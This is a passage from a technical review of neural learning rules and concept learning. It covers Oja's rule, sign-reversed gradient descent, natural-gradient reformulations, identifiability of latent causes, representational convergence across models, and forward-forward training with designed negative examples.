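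That conclusion changes if the weights stay at length 1, as they do under the averaged rule when they start there. The gradient of half the output variance is 4p in the p direction and q in the q direction. Removing the part that points outwards, towards longer weights, leaves p(4 − V) and q(1 − V), which is exactly Oja's rule. The same subtraction works for any number of inputs, so Oja's rule is gradient ascent on the variance that the neuron captures, restricted to the sphere of unit-length weights.

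Away from the sphere, the captured variance can fall because Oja's rule shrinks weights that are too long. But the variance divided by the squared length of the weights never falls, wherever the neuron starts. On the sphere, Oja's rule has a true objective even though it fails the symmetry test in ordinary coordinates, so failing that test does not prove that a rule has no objective.

### A rule with one sign flipped

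*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies a more troublesome case, gradient descent with the sign of the rule reversed for some of the connections. The smallest example is again the two-weight network. The rate of w₁ stays at w₂(t − w₁w₂), but the rate of w₂ becomes −w₁(t − w₁w₂). The cross-effects now have equal size and opposite sign, so the network as a whole has no objective. Each weight taken alone does have one, since w₁ descends the loss and w₂ climbs it.

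The reversed rule still stops wherever the error is zero. With a target of 1, the weights (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1, so both are perfect solutions. After a small disturbance, learning in w₁ shrinks the error at a rate of w₂², while learning in w₂ enlarges it at a rate of w₁². The net growth rate, w₁² − w₂², is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75 at (0.5, 2), so the error dies away. At (2, 0.5) it is +3.75, so the error grows. Comparing the two networks' outputs or losses at these solutions would not reveal this difference.

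This rule keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so the weights can only move around a circle. If the disturbance makes the output slightly too high, they move from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2). The output rises to 2.125 along the way, and the loss rises to 0.63 before returning to zero. If the disturbance makes the output slightly too low, the weights travel farther, in the opposite direction, to (−0.5, −2), and the loss peaks at about 4.9. An engineer watching the loss would see a sudden failure followed by a complete recovery.

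If the squares of the two starting weights add up to less than 2, the circle doesn't reach any solution and the weights go round it forever. From (0.5, 0.5), the output swings between 0.25 and −0.25, while ordinary gradient descent from the same point would reach the target. This case can't have a Lyapunov function either, because the weights return to their starting point after each lap, and a quantity that always falls can't return to its starting value.

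Larger networks tolerate reversing the rule for some connections, depending on where those connections are. Ninou and colleagues analysed linear networks with one hidden layer and a single output, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" of the same shape. They reversed the rule for every connection leaving a chosen neuron.

- When the reversed connections lead into the hidden layer, the zero-error solutions lose their stability once there are more than about 0.3 inputs per hidden neuron. The fraction of reversed neurons matters little. In simulations with 220 neurons, the weights then wandered chaotically and performance collapsed.
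- When the reversed connections lead from the hidden layer to the output, the fraction matters a great deal, and at most half can be reversed before the solutions become unstable. Even beyond that point, the simulated networks often reached a low error. The loss spiked, as in the two-weight example, and the weights then found another solution.

Reversal even helped in some nonlinear networks. With 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, reversing a single weight out of 1,010 made learning faster, apparently because the sideways motion carried the weights past places where gradient descent slows down. The advantage shrank as the researchers reversed more output weights, but it remained with up to half of them reversed. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks. In the simulations that tested stability, the researchers rescaled the weights after every pass to keep their overall size fixed,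 which prevents one obvious way an unstable rule can fail.

### Excitation and inhibition

Ninou and colleagues show that brain-like wiring can have the same effect as reversing a sign by hand, even under an ordinary Hebbian rule. Most nerve cells either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit all of them. An example is a neuron that receives one connection from an excitatory cell and one from an inhibitory cell, both of which also receive input from outside.

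Strengthening the excitatory connection makes the receiving neuron more active. Hebb's rule depends on that activity, so the inhibitory connection grows faster. Strengthening the inhibitory connection makes the receiving neuron less active, so the excitatory connection grows more slowly. The connections' effects on each other's growth have opposite signs, as in the two-weight example, so the rule has no objective.

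The conflict disappears if the inhibitory cells receive no outside input. Earlier theorists had derived networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons from a stated objective, and Ninou and colleagues found that one well-known design avoids the conflict this way. Adding outside input to its inhibitory cells, or connections among its excitatory cells, would bring back the sideways terms. Whether a Hebbian circuit has an objective can therefore depend on how it is wired, even when every connection follows the same rule.

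Feedback alignment also fails the symmetry test except in special cases, although it usually lowers the loss. The test therefore checks one exact property but can't determine whether learning is useful.

### One rule, many objectives

The opposite difficulty is that a rule that lowers one loss will also lower a great many others. A weight change Δw lowers a loss L as long as the inner product ∇L · Δw is negative, where ∇L is the gradient. Any change that points less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent meets this condition.

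Bredenberg and Savin give a short proof that a rule that reduces one loss reduces infinitely many. Passing the loss through an increasing function, for example by cubing it and adding the original, multiplies its gradient by a positive number. The gradient's inner product with the rule's update therefore keeps the same sign, and the rule reduces the new loss too. Both losses are also lowest at the same weights, so neither the learning nor the final weights distinguish them. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that choosing one objective from such a family "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system."

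The proof covers only rescaled versions of one loss, which all rank the possible networks in the same order, so a sceptic could call them one aim in different units. But aims that differ in substance can also look the same while they are being observed. Suppose the two-weight network has a target of 2 and its output starts at 1. Gradient descent on the squared error raises the output towards 2, and so does a rule that makes the output as large as possible. At the start, the two have exactly the same gradient. Both keep raising the output until it reaches 2, where gradient descent on the squared error stops and the other rule continues.

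Oja's rule increases both the variance of the brightness neuron's output and the neuron's weight on brightness. From the first data set alone, either could be the rule's objective. Multiplying the shape input by 3 distinguishes the two, because the variance still rises while the weight on brightness falls. An observer who can change the data can narrow down the possible objectives much faster.

Bredenberg and Savin mention an ongoing debate in neuroscience about why certain synapses change. Some theorists have proposed that they change to keep a cell's excitation and inhibition in balance. Others argue that the balance is a by-product of a more elaborate scheme for predicting sensory input. A measurement showing that the balance improves during learning fits both accounts.

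### Rewriting learning as natural gradient descent

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) offers a way to describe rules that fail the symmetry test as gradient descent. The steepest direction depends on how we measure the length of a step. If a step in w₂ counts as ten times longer than the same step in w₁, the steepest downhill direction shifts towards w₁. *Natural gradient descent* follows the steepest direction under a measure of length given by a matrix called a *metric*.

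They prove that whenever a continuous rule lowers a loss, a suitable metric exists. Write g for the rule's update and y for the straight-downhill direction, −∇L. The metric M has to be symmetric, give every step a positive size, and satisfy Mg = y. One such matrix is

M = yyᵀ / (yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions at right angles to g. Multiplying by g removes the second term and leaves y. The construction works only if yᵀg is positive, which is the inner-product condition again.

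The spiral described above is an example, with half the squared distance from zero as the loss. At the point (1, 0), the rule's update is (−1, −1) and the direction straight downhill is (−1, 0). The metric with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) turns the update into the downhill direction. This metric works only where w₂ is zero, and as the weights spiral inwards the metric has to rotate with them. No fixed metric works for this rule, whatever the loss.

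Once a loss is chosen, the theorem allows a precise comparison between a rule and gradient descent. The paper calculates how distorted the metric has to be, measured by the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. The smallest possible ratio is (1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|), where ψ is the angle between the update and straight downhill. It is 1 for exact gradient descent, about 6 at 45 degrees and about 130 at 80 degrees. The paper also applies the method to feedback alignment in a simple network learning handwritten digits.

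The proof starts with a loss that the rule is known to lower and builds the metric from the rule's own updates, so it can't be used to discover an objective that nobody had thought of. The metric isn't unique either, since many choices of uᵢ work. Bredenberg and Savin warn that a theory becomes empty if it defines the brain's objective as behaving exactly as the brain does. A metric that may change freely at every step comes close to this, because it can fit any path that lowers the loss.

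The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Shoji and colleagues allow temporary setbacks as long as the loss is lower after some fixed period, and they conjecture that every sequence of updates that improves the loss overall fits their scheme. That could include a run in which the flipped rule climbs out of one solution and descends into another, but not one in which small weights circle forever. Ninou and colleagues give that case as their counterexample. They didn't see such failures in larger networks with only a minority of output connections reversed, though they couldn't rule them out.

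### Gradient descent that looks Hebbian

Neuroscientists often take Hebbian changes at synapses as evidence that the brain doesn't use gradient descent. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025) argue in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners* that this inference is unsafe. Engineers usually add *weight decay* to training, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. When training settles, the learning signal must on average cancel the decay, so it must push the weights away from zero. A Hebbian update also pushes them away from zero, so it points in partly the same direction as the learning signal.

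The argument assumes nothing about the learning signal except that it balances the weight decay. If the average signal equals γW, where W is the layer's weight matrix and γ is the strength of the decay, then its inner product with the average Hebbian update is γ times the average squared activity entering the next layer, which is positive for any learning rule.

The researchers tested this on a small network trained to imitate another. They measured the cosine similarity between the learning signal and the Hebbian update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Adam is a widely used refinement of gradient descent, and direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random weights. The figures are for the network's second layer, except for direct feedback alignment, where they are for the first. The last row uses signals from an untrained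 random network, with a sign chosen only to keep the weights near a set size.

| Source of the learning signal | No decay | Decay 0.00005 | Decay 0.0005 | Decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | weights collapsed to zero |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Random network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

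With the strongest decay, the random signal looks nearly as Hebbian as gradient descent, although it can't train the network to do the task. So looking Hebbian isn't evidence for or against a global objective. In a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, gradient descent reached 0.88 and the random signal 0.09, so the strength of the effect varies a good deal.

Random noise in the weights has the opposite effect. It tends to spread the weights out, the learning signal has to pull them back, and the result looks anti-Hebbian. The networks that performed best on new data showed little alignment in either direction. In larger networks, some layers became more anti-Hebbian as the decay increased, which Koplow and colleagues can't yet explain. When they trained networks with Hebbian rules, including Oja's, the updates showed no alignment with the gradient of the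 task's loss, so their result doesn't show that Hebbian learning is a form of gradient descent.

### Identifying the rule from recordings

A longer record of learning might identify a network's learning rule better than the direction of individual changes, which can mislead. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 artificial networks on image and sound tasks with four learning rules. These were two ordinary gradient methods (gradient descent with momentum, and Adam), feedback alignment, and *information alignment*, which also trains the feedback weights. They recorded simple statistics of each layer during training, such as the average size of its activity, and trained a classifier to identify the rule from these statistics.

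Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best classifier hardly ever confused one rule with another, and when classifiers erred, they mostly confused Adam with gradient descent. The best classifier did nearly as well on types of network it hadn't been trained on. It did worse on new tasks, especially when it was trained on networks that had learned with labels and tested on networks that had learned without them.

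The researchers then made the recordings more realistic. A few measurements spread over training worked better than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds. When the classifier only had to tell feedback alignment from information alignment, recordings of activity were least affected by noise and missing neurons. A few hundred neurons might be enough, which current electrodes can record. Measurements of the weights worked well only when they contained very little noise.

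Nobody has the labelled examples that such a classifier would need for a brain. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes an experiment that does not need them. In a brain-machine interface, an animal moves a cursor with its neural activity alone, and the experimenter chooses the formula that converts activity into movement. The experimenter can therefore calculate the true gradient, which is normally impossible in a living brain.

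The proposed experiment suddenly changes the formula that converts neural activity into cursor movement, then tracks how the activity adapts. If the brain learns from a detailed error signal, it needs an internal estimate of how each neuron moves the cursor. That estimate will be out of date after the change, so learning should drift in a predictable wrong direction. Learning by trial and error from reward needs no such estimate and should follow the true gradient on average. The experimenter compares the observed change in activity with both predictions and picks the closer one.

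In simulated networks the method picked the right rule under a range of conditions, even when the researchers had to work out the internal estimate from the recorded activity. It failed in three situations:

- The internal estimate was already close to the true formula, so that both rules predicted the same change.
- The network learned from reward, but strong feedback about the cursor's position dominated its activity.
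- The network learned from errors, and the noise in its activity varied in only a few directions.

Portes and colleagues expect that real experiments might require recording many neurons over long periods. They also note that several kinds of learning may happen in different places at once.

Neither method can detect a missing objective. All four rules in the study by Nayebi and colleagues use the error from a global loss. They left out pure Hebbian learning because it fails to train deep networks. Both rules in the cursor experiment serve the same goal of bringing the cursor to its target. A classifier trained only on rules with a global loss will label any input as one of those rules.

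An experiment by Cao and colleagues comes closer, because it shows whether a task has shaped a hidden layer at all. Their network learned 15 properties of eight plants and animals. Each item had its own input neuron, so the inputs did not indicate that an oak is more like a pine than like a bird. Any such similarity in the hidden layer had to come from the targets. Under gradient descent, the hidden layer did represent the two trees as similar. When a strong Hebbian term was added to the first layer's learning rule, the network still learned every property, and unusually fast, but its hidden layer no longer represented related items as similar.

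## Whether the data alone decide which concepts are learned

Designers would have less need to steer a network if any capable learner, whatever its learning rule, ended up with the concepts that people use. The neuron that learned brightness when its designer wanted shape suggests that this may not happen, but that network was tiny. A large network that has to account for widely varied data might have to learn about shape.

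The answer depends on what it means to learn a concept, which could be any of the following:

- *Presence*: some readout can recover the information from the representation.
- *Separation*: the concept has a direction of its own. This is a weighted sum of neuron activities that changes with the concept and nothing else, and an observer can find it without already knowing the concept.
- *Human match*: what changes along that direction is what people mean by the word, so that a direction for trees responds to saplings but not to painted scenery.

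### Why a rotation goes unnoticed

Suppose that two independent causes, brightness b and shape s, produce a set of pictures. Each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a picture is then

p(b, s) = (1/2π) exp(−(b² + s²)/2).

This depends only on b² + s², the squared distance from the centre, so the pictures form a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (b + s)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. Since u² + v² = b² + s², the density stays the same. Like the true causes, u and v are independent and have variance 1. A learner that has only the pictures can explain them equally well by b and s, by u and v, or by a pair at any other angle, and more pictures won't help it choose between them.

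As with Oja's rule for a whole layer, a network with one neuron for u and one for v keeps the information about shape, since s = (u + v)/√2, but doesn't separate it. Only someone who already knew the shapes could tell that this sum was special.

The problem remains when the variances are unequal. With the earlier variances of 4 for brightness and 1 for shape, Oja's rule converges on the brightness input. But the data would be the same if the first input were √2(c₁ + c₂) and the second were (c₁ − c₂)/√2, where c₁ and c₂ are the real causes, each with variance 1. The rule would still converge on the first input, which would now be a mixture of the two causes. Two networks trained with this rule would therefore learn the same feature, but it would match neither cause.

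Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different versions of it always produce different data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that when the mixing is linear, the rotation problem arises only with Gaussian causes. If b and s are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pictures fill a square, and u and v are no longer independent, because v must be 0 when u is at its maximum of 1.41. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover the causes, up to their order, sign and scale.

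This solution fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois found in 1952. It takes the grey level of any pixel as one cause. The other cause is a second pixel's rank among all the pictures in which the first pixel has the same level. That rank is evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever the first pixel's level, so the two causes are independent, and together they determine both pixels. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) calls the result absurd, since independence alone would allow any measured variable to count as a cause. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999 and, according to *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021), showed that there are infinitely many solutions with no trivial relation to one another.

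### The disentanglement experiment

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem about *disentanglement*, the aim of giving each cause its own number in the representation. If two or more causes are independent and have a probability density, they can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

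For two causes spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such remix converts each value to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The pair (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). A method that recovers the original causes from the pictures would give the wrong answer in a world where the remixed variables were the real causes, because the pictures in that world would be identical. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite unlabelled data would not remove the problem. The theorem applies to learners with and without a global loss.

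It covers arbitrary data, however, and real data might have structure that happens to lead common methods to the right answer. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of pictures generated from known causes. They used six methods, all of which train a network to compress a picture into ten numbers and reconstruct it, with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. For each method, they tried six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points per strength.

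Method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random start accounted for the rest. A lucky run with bad settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify good runs without labels. Settings chosen for their score on one data set matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7 percent of the time when the data set and metric stayed the same, but only 54.9 percent of the time when both changed.

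The experiment used toy pictures and methods from 2018, so the percentages may not carry over to current networks. It is still good evidence that separation does not happen by default. It has little bearing on presence, because a network can reconstruct a picture well from numbers that thoroughly mix the concepts.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

In the rotation example, a little extra information is enough to rule out u and v. Let b′ and s′ be the causes on a second occasion, such as a moment later, and let v′ be the rotated variable v on that occasion. If brightness and shape remain independent of each other across the two occasions, the covariance of b and s′ is zero, while the covariance of u and v′ is half the difference between the covariance of s and s′ and that of b and b′.

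| Added assumption | Example | True pair | Rotated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time structure | From one moment to the next, brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with itself and shape 0.1 | Covariance 0 | Covariance −0.4 |
| Auxiliary variable | In pictures known to be from outdoors, brightness has variance 4 and shape 1 | Covariance 0 | Covariance −1.5 |
| Paired views | Two photographs show the same shape under unrelated lighting | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0.5 |
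| Sparse changes | Shape rises by 1 and brightness stays the same | One number changes | Both change, by 0.71 |

Each assumption can fail. If brightness and shape were Gaussian and each had a correlation of 0.9 with its own earlier values, the rotated pair would also have zero covariance and the ambiguity would return. An early proof for nonlinear mixing therefore required every cause to have a different pattern of correlation over time, a condition that Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. Later proofs drop this condition but require the causes to be sufficiently non-Gaussian.

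*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that an auxiliary variable can be a time segment, a class label or an experimental condition. The proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch requires more segments than the data have dimensions, and causes that vary enough between segments. Even then, the simplest models recover only the square of each cause, so a learner could tell how far the lighting was from average but not whether it was bright or dark. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) discusses an alternative that needs no side information but assumes a sparse pattern of connections between causes and measurements, which also may not hold in practice.

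Choosing among these assumptions is a form of steering. Suppose a designer trains a network to keep whatever two paired photographs have in common. The network keeps shape if each pair shows one object under two lamps, and brightness if each pair shows two objects under one lamp. The photographs have no labels, but the designer chose the pairs based on an idea of what matters.

The learning rule must also be able to use the extra information. On average, Oja's rule responds only to the covariance of the inputs at a single moment, so shuffling a video's frames doesn't change what it learns. A rule that multiplied a neuron's present input by its own activity a moment earlier would still be local, and it would favour brightness in the time example because brightness persists longer. With backpropagation too, recovery of the underlying variables tends to be approximate. In simulations in *Understanding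 Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026), networks trained to predict their own future representations recovered these variables with some nonlinear distortion.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

People seldom face this ambiguity with one another. A child can learn the word "tree" from a few examples, which suggests that the child had already grouped trees together. The researcher John Wentworth developed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which explains this by proposing that the world itself favours certain summaries and that a wide range of intelligent agents will find them.

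*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two measurements, X₁ and X₂, but explain the measurements with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must satisfy *mediation*, which means that the measurements are independent once its value is known. A hidden variable is *redundant* if it can be worked out from either measurement alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, because it can be worked out from any part of the gas and distant parts have nothing else in common.

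Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he chose, if and only if hers meets both conditions. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's variable would then have to be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

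The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, but the function connecting them may be complicated. It also requires both agents to divide the world into the same measurements. Such variables don't always exist. For example, no exact one exists for two Gaussian measurements with a correlation of 0.5, because no informative function of the first always equals a function of the second.

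In a series of online posts, two researchers who sign themselves Sam and Jan look for a mechanism by which the brain forms concepts. They hope that an AI that forms concepts as people do would more easily understand what people mean by "tree", and eventually what they value. Their candidate is Hebbian learning, which tends to pick up features that many inputs share.

In a simple example, one lamp affects ten pixels equally, and each pixel also has independent noise. Shape raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The lamp, the shape and each pixel's noise all have variance 1. Equal weights on all ten pixels give an output variance of 11, while the best weights for shape, 0.71 and −0.71 on the first two pixels, give 3. Oja's rule favors the weights with the largest output variance, so a neuron that uses it learns the lamp. Hebbian connections among neurons in the same layer have a similar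 effect. They grow in proportion to how strongly the neurons vary together, so the layer amplifies signals that reach many neurons.

This explains how learners with similar senses could come to share concepts without a teacher. But the shared concept in the example is again brightness, and rescaling the inputs would change it. So the argument supports agreement between brains with similar eyes better than between a brain and a machine with different sensors. Even people may share only some concepts. One reader replied to Sam and Jan that most preliterate cultures seem to have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal".

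### Whether large networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more like those of vision models. The paper suggests that few representations can serve many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to learn them, and that training tends to produce simple solutions.

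They also give a mathematical argument. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, the inner product of the representations of observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both networks arrive at the same inner products.

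But rotating a representation leaves all its inner products unchanged, so even if two networks converged perfectly in this sense, one could use b and s while the other used u and v. Such convergence therefore wouldn't establish separation. Real pictures and captions also don't match exactly, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

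Their main measure takes each picture and its caption, finds the ten nearest neighbours in each network, and calculates the share the networks have in common. The score between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Four studies from 2026 disagree about how to interpret such scores.

Larger networks can look more alike by chance, so Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared similarity scores with those from randomly re-paired pictures and captions. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the whole arrangement of items.

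*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test against convergence. When the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model might match it to one of the same make. Overlap stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the networks share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

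By contrast, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They linked all the items in each representation by the shortest possible tree and found that more capable models shared more of the links, though agreement on exact distances was much weaker.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies conflict because they apply tests of different strictness. About 88 percent of the shared tree links that they examined joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of the tree evidence is local. They also found that the correction for chance could itself remove a trend when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. Global convergence therefore remains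 an open question. They attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024. That is true, but pairs of networks that both read text, or both read images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Networks can therefore agree on the finer test, but vision models and language models do not agree with each other on it.

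This evidence supports shared broad categories. It doesn't address separation, because rotating a representation leaves neighbours and distances unchanged. Better evidence for separation comes from earlier work, cited by Huh and colleagues, that found individual neurons responding to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Theory also suggests that labels help only partly. According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a sufficiently large network learning to classify can at best recover the relevant causes up to linear mixing. Giving each cause its own direction requires further conditions.

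Agreement between networks doesn't show that their concepts match human ones either, since the networks may share the same mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for representation. A comparison with people is more informative. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together, once in images and once in text, and both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours. This supports a match with human concepts for colour, but colour is much simpler than "tree" or "happy person".

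Most of these networks learned by backpropagation, so they provide little evidence about local rules. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) compared networks with human brain recordings and found similarities of 0.799 for backpropagation, 0.794 for local losses and 0.813 for the forward-forward algorithm. The forward-forward network classified only 55 percent of its test examples correctly, compared with 64 percent for the network trained with local losses. Without an untrained network's score for comparison, similarity scores this close are weak evidence about the learning rule. Cao and colleagues' small network is clearer evidence that the rule matters, because a strong Hebbian term changed which items it represented as similar.

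## Giving each layer or neuron its own goal

A designer who wants a network to learn shape can't rely on unlabelled data or a plain Hebbian rule to favour shape over other features. One alternative is to give each layer or neuron its own objective, which still avoids a global loss. But nobody knows in advance what a hidden neuron's activity should be, so the designer needs another way to judge it.

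### Telling real examples from false ones

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains every layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. The real examples are *positive* and the false ones *negative*. With labelled handwritten digits, training works like this:

1. Write a label into an empty corner of each picture. The result is a positive example if the label is correct and a negative one if it is wrong.
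2. Run the example through the layer and add up the squares of the neurons' activities. This sum is the layer's *goodness*, G. Activities of 1, 2 and 0 give a goodness of 5.
3. Compare G with a fixed threshold θ. The estimated probability that the example is positive is p = 1/(1 + e^(θ − G)), which is 0.73 if θ is 4.
4. Change the layer's weights to raise p for positive examples and lower it for negative ones. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one.
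5. Rescale the activity to a standard length and pass it to the next layer, which repeats the procedure.

To classify a new picture, an engineer runs the network once with each of the ten labels and picks the label that gives the highest goodness.

The resulting weight changes are close to Hebb's rule. For a weight between an input x and a neuron with activity a, gradient descent gives a change of 2η(1 − p)ax on a positive example and −2ηpax on a negative one. The change is therefore Hebbian on positive examples and anti-Hebbian on negative ones, in proportion to how wrong the layer was. Apart from its inputs, the layer needs only one outside signal, which marks the current example as positive or negative.

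The rescaling in step 5 prevents a trivial solution. Suppose the first layer's activity is (3, 4) for a positive example and (0.3, 0.4) for a negative one, so that its goodness is 25 and 0.25. If the second layer received these numbers directly, it would respond ten times as strongly to the positive example with almost any weights. It would satisfy its objective by reproducing the first layer's difference in goodness. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) points out that this makes the second layer redundant. Dividing each pattern by its length turns both into (0.6, 0.8), which removes the difference in length, so the second layer can tell the examples apart only if the directions of their activity differ.

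The standard length also matters, because a length of 1 leaves each neuron in a wide layer with very little activity. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, found that this made goodness in the later layers fall almost to zero, and that setting the average squared activity to 1 fixed the problem. Rescaling also discards any information about the label that the length carried. But accuracy still fell short of backpropagation's when *Mono-Forward* (2025) removed the rescaling from a variant of the algorithm, so the lost information probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

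### Choosing the negative examples

The positive examples are the data, but the designer has to invent the negative ones, and *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) notes that there is more than one way to do this. The brightness and shape example shows how much depends on this choice. A linear neuron has weight p on brightness, which has variance 4, and weight q on shape, which has variance 1. Shape is +1 for round objects and −1 for square ones. The neuron also has weight r on a label coded the same way. Suppose that the weight vector (p, q, r) is kept at length 1 and that learning only widens the gap in average goodness between positives and negatives. Only the last row of the table uses the label.

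| Negative examples | Gap in average goodness | Weights that make it largest |
|---|---|---|
| Blank pictures | 4p² + q² | All on brightness |
| Normal lighting, but shape variance cut to 0.25 | 0.75q² | All on shape |
| Normal shapes, but brightness variance cut to 1 | 3p² | All on brightness |
| Normal pictures with the wrong label | 4qr | Equal on shape and label |

With blank negatives, the gap is the variance of the neuron's output, so the neuron learns the same thing as it would under Oja's rule. In the second row, brightness varies just as much but contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. With wrong labels, the neuron learns to detect whether shape and label match. Its goodness is 2 when they do and 0 when they don't, and brightness again cancels out. The designer has steered the neuron from brightness to shape without rescaling any input or changing the rule.

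Negatives therefore work best when they resemble real data in everything except what the network should learn. *The Integrated Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) recommends negatives that share real data's low-level features but differ in their high-level ones. Hinton's method for unlabelled digits follows this principle by using a mask with large patches to combine parts of two digits into one image, as *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback* (2023) describes. The strokes look right up close, but the whole image isn't a digit. Brenig and Timofte (2023) report in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* that this method performs about as well on MNIST as using wrong labels.

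*Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) argues that negatives made with random wrong labels are often trivial early in training and can be hard enough to disrupt it later. Its method starts with negatives whose goodness is close to the threshold and gradually adds harder ones.

Masks work poorly on colour photographs, so Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, proposed a recipe for any kind of data. A positive example is a picture added to itself, and a negative is the sum of two different pictures. With labels only in the final readout, a three-layer network reached 80.75 percent on CIFAR-10, almost the same as SoftHebb's 80.3. But a recipe that works on anything expresses little about what the designer wants. For a linear neuron whose output has mean zero and variance V, average goodness is 4V on the positives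 and 2V on the negatives. The gap is 2V, so the neuron again learns whatever varies most. (The real networks have nonlinear neurons and standardised pictures, so they can learn more than this.)

Changing the negatives doesn't always change the useful part of what a network learns. Giannitrapani and Frezza trained networks to tell clean photographs from blurred, compressed or noisy ones. When they calibrated the strength of the distortions, the layers failed at this objective, with goodness separating clean pictures from distorted ones no better than chance. Yet a readout could still identify the object 41.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 percent with uncalibrated distortions.

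### When a layer satisfies its objective without learning

A layer's loss can also fall without the layer getting any better at telling positive examples from negative ones. Many versions of forward-forward drop the threshold and use log(1 + e^(G₋ − G₊)), a loss that depends only on the gap between negative and positive goodness. If negative goodness is 1.0 and positive goodness is 1.1, the loss is 0.64. Multiplying all the layer's weights by 10 multiplies both goodness values by 100, so the gap grows to 10 and the loss falls almost to zero.

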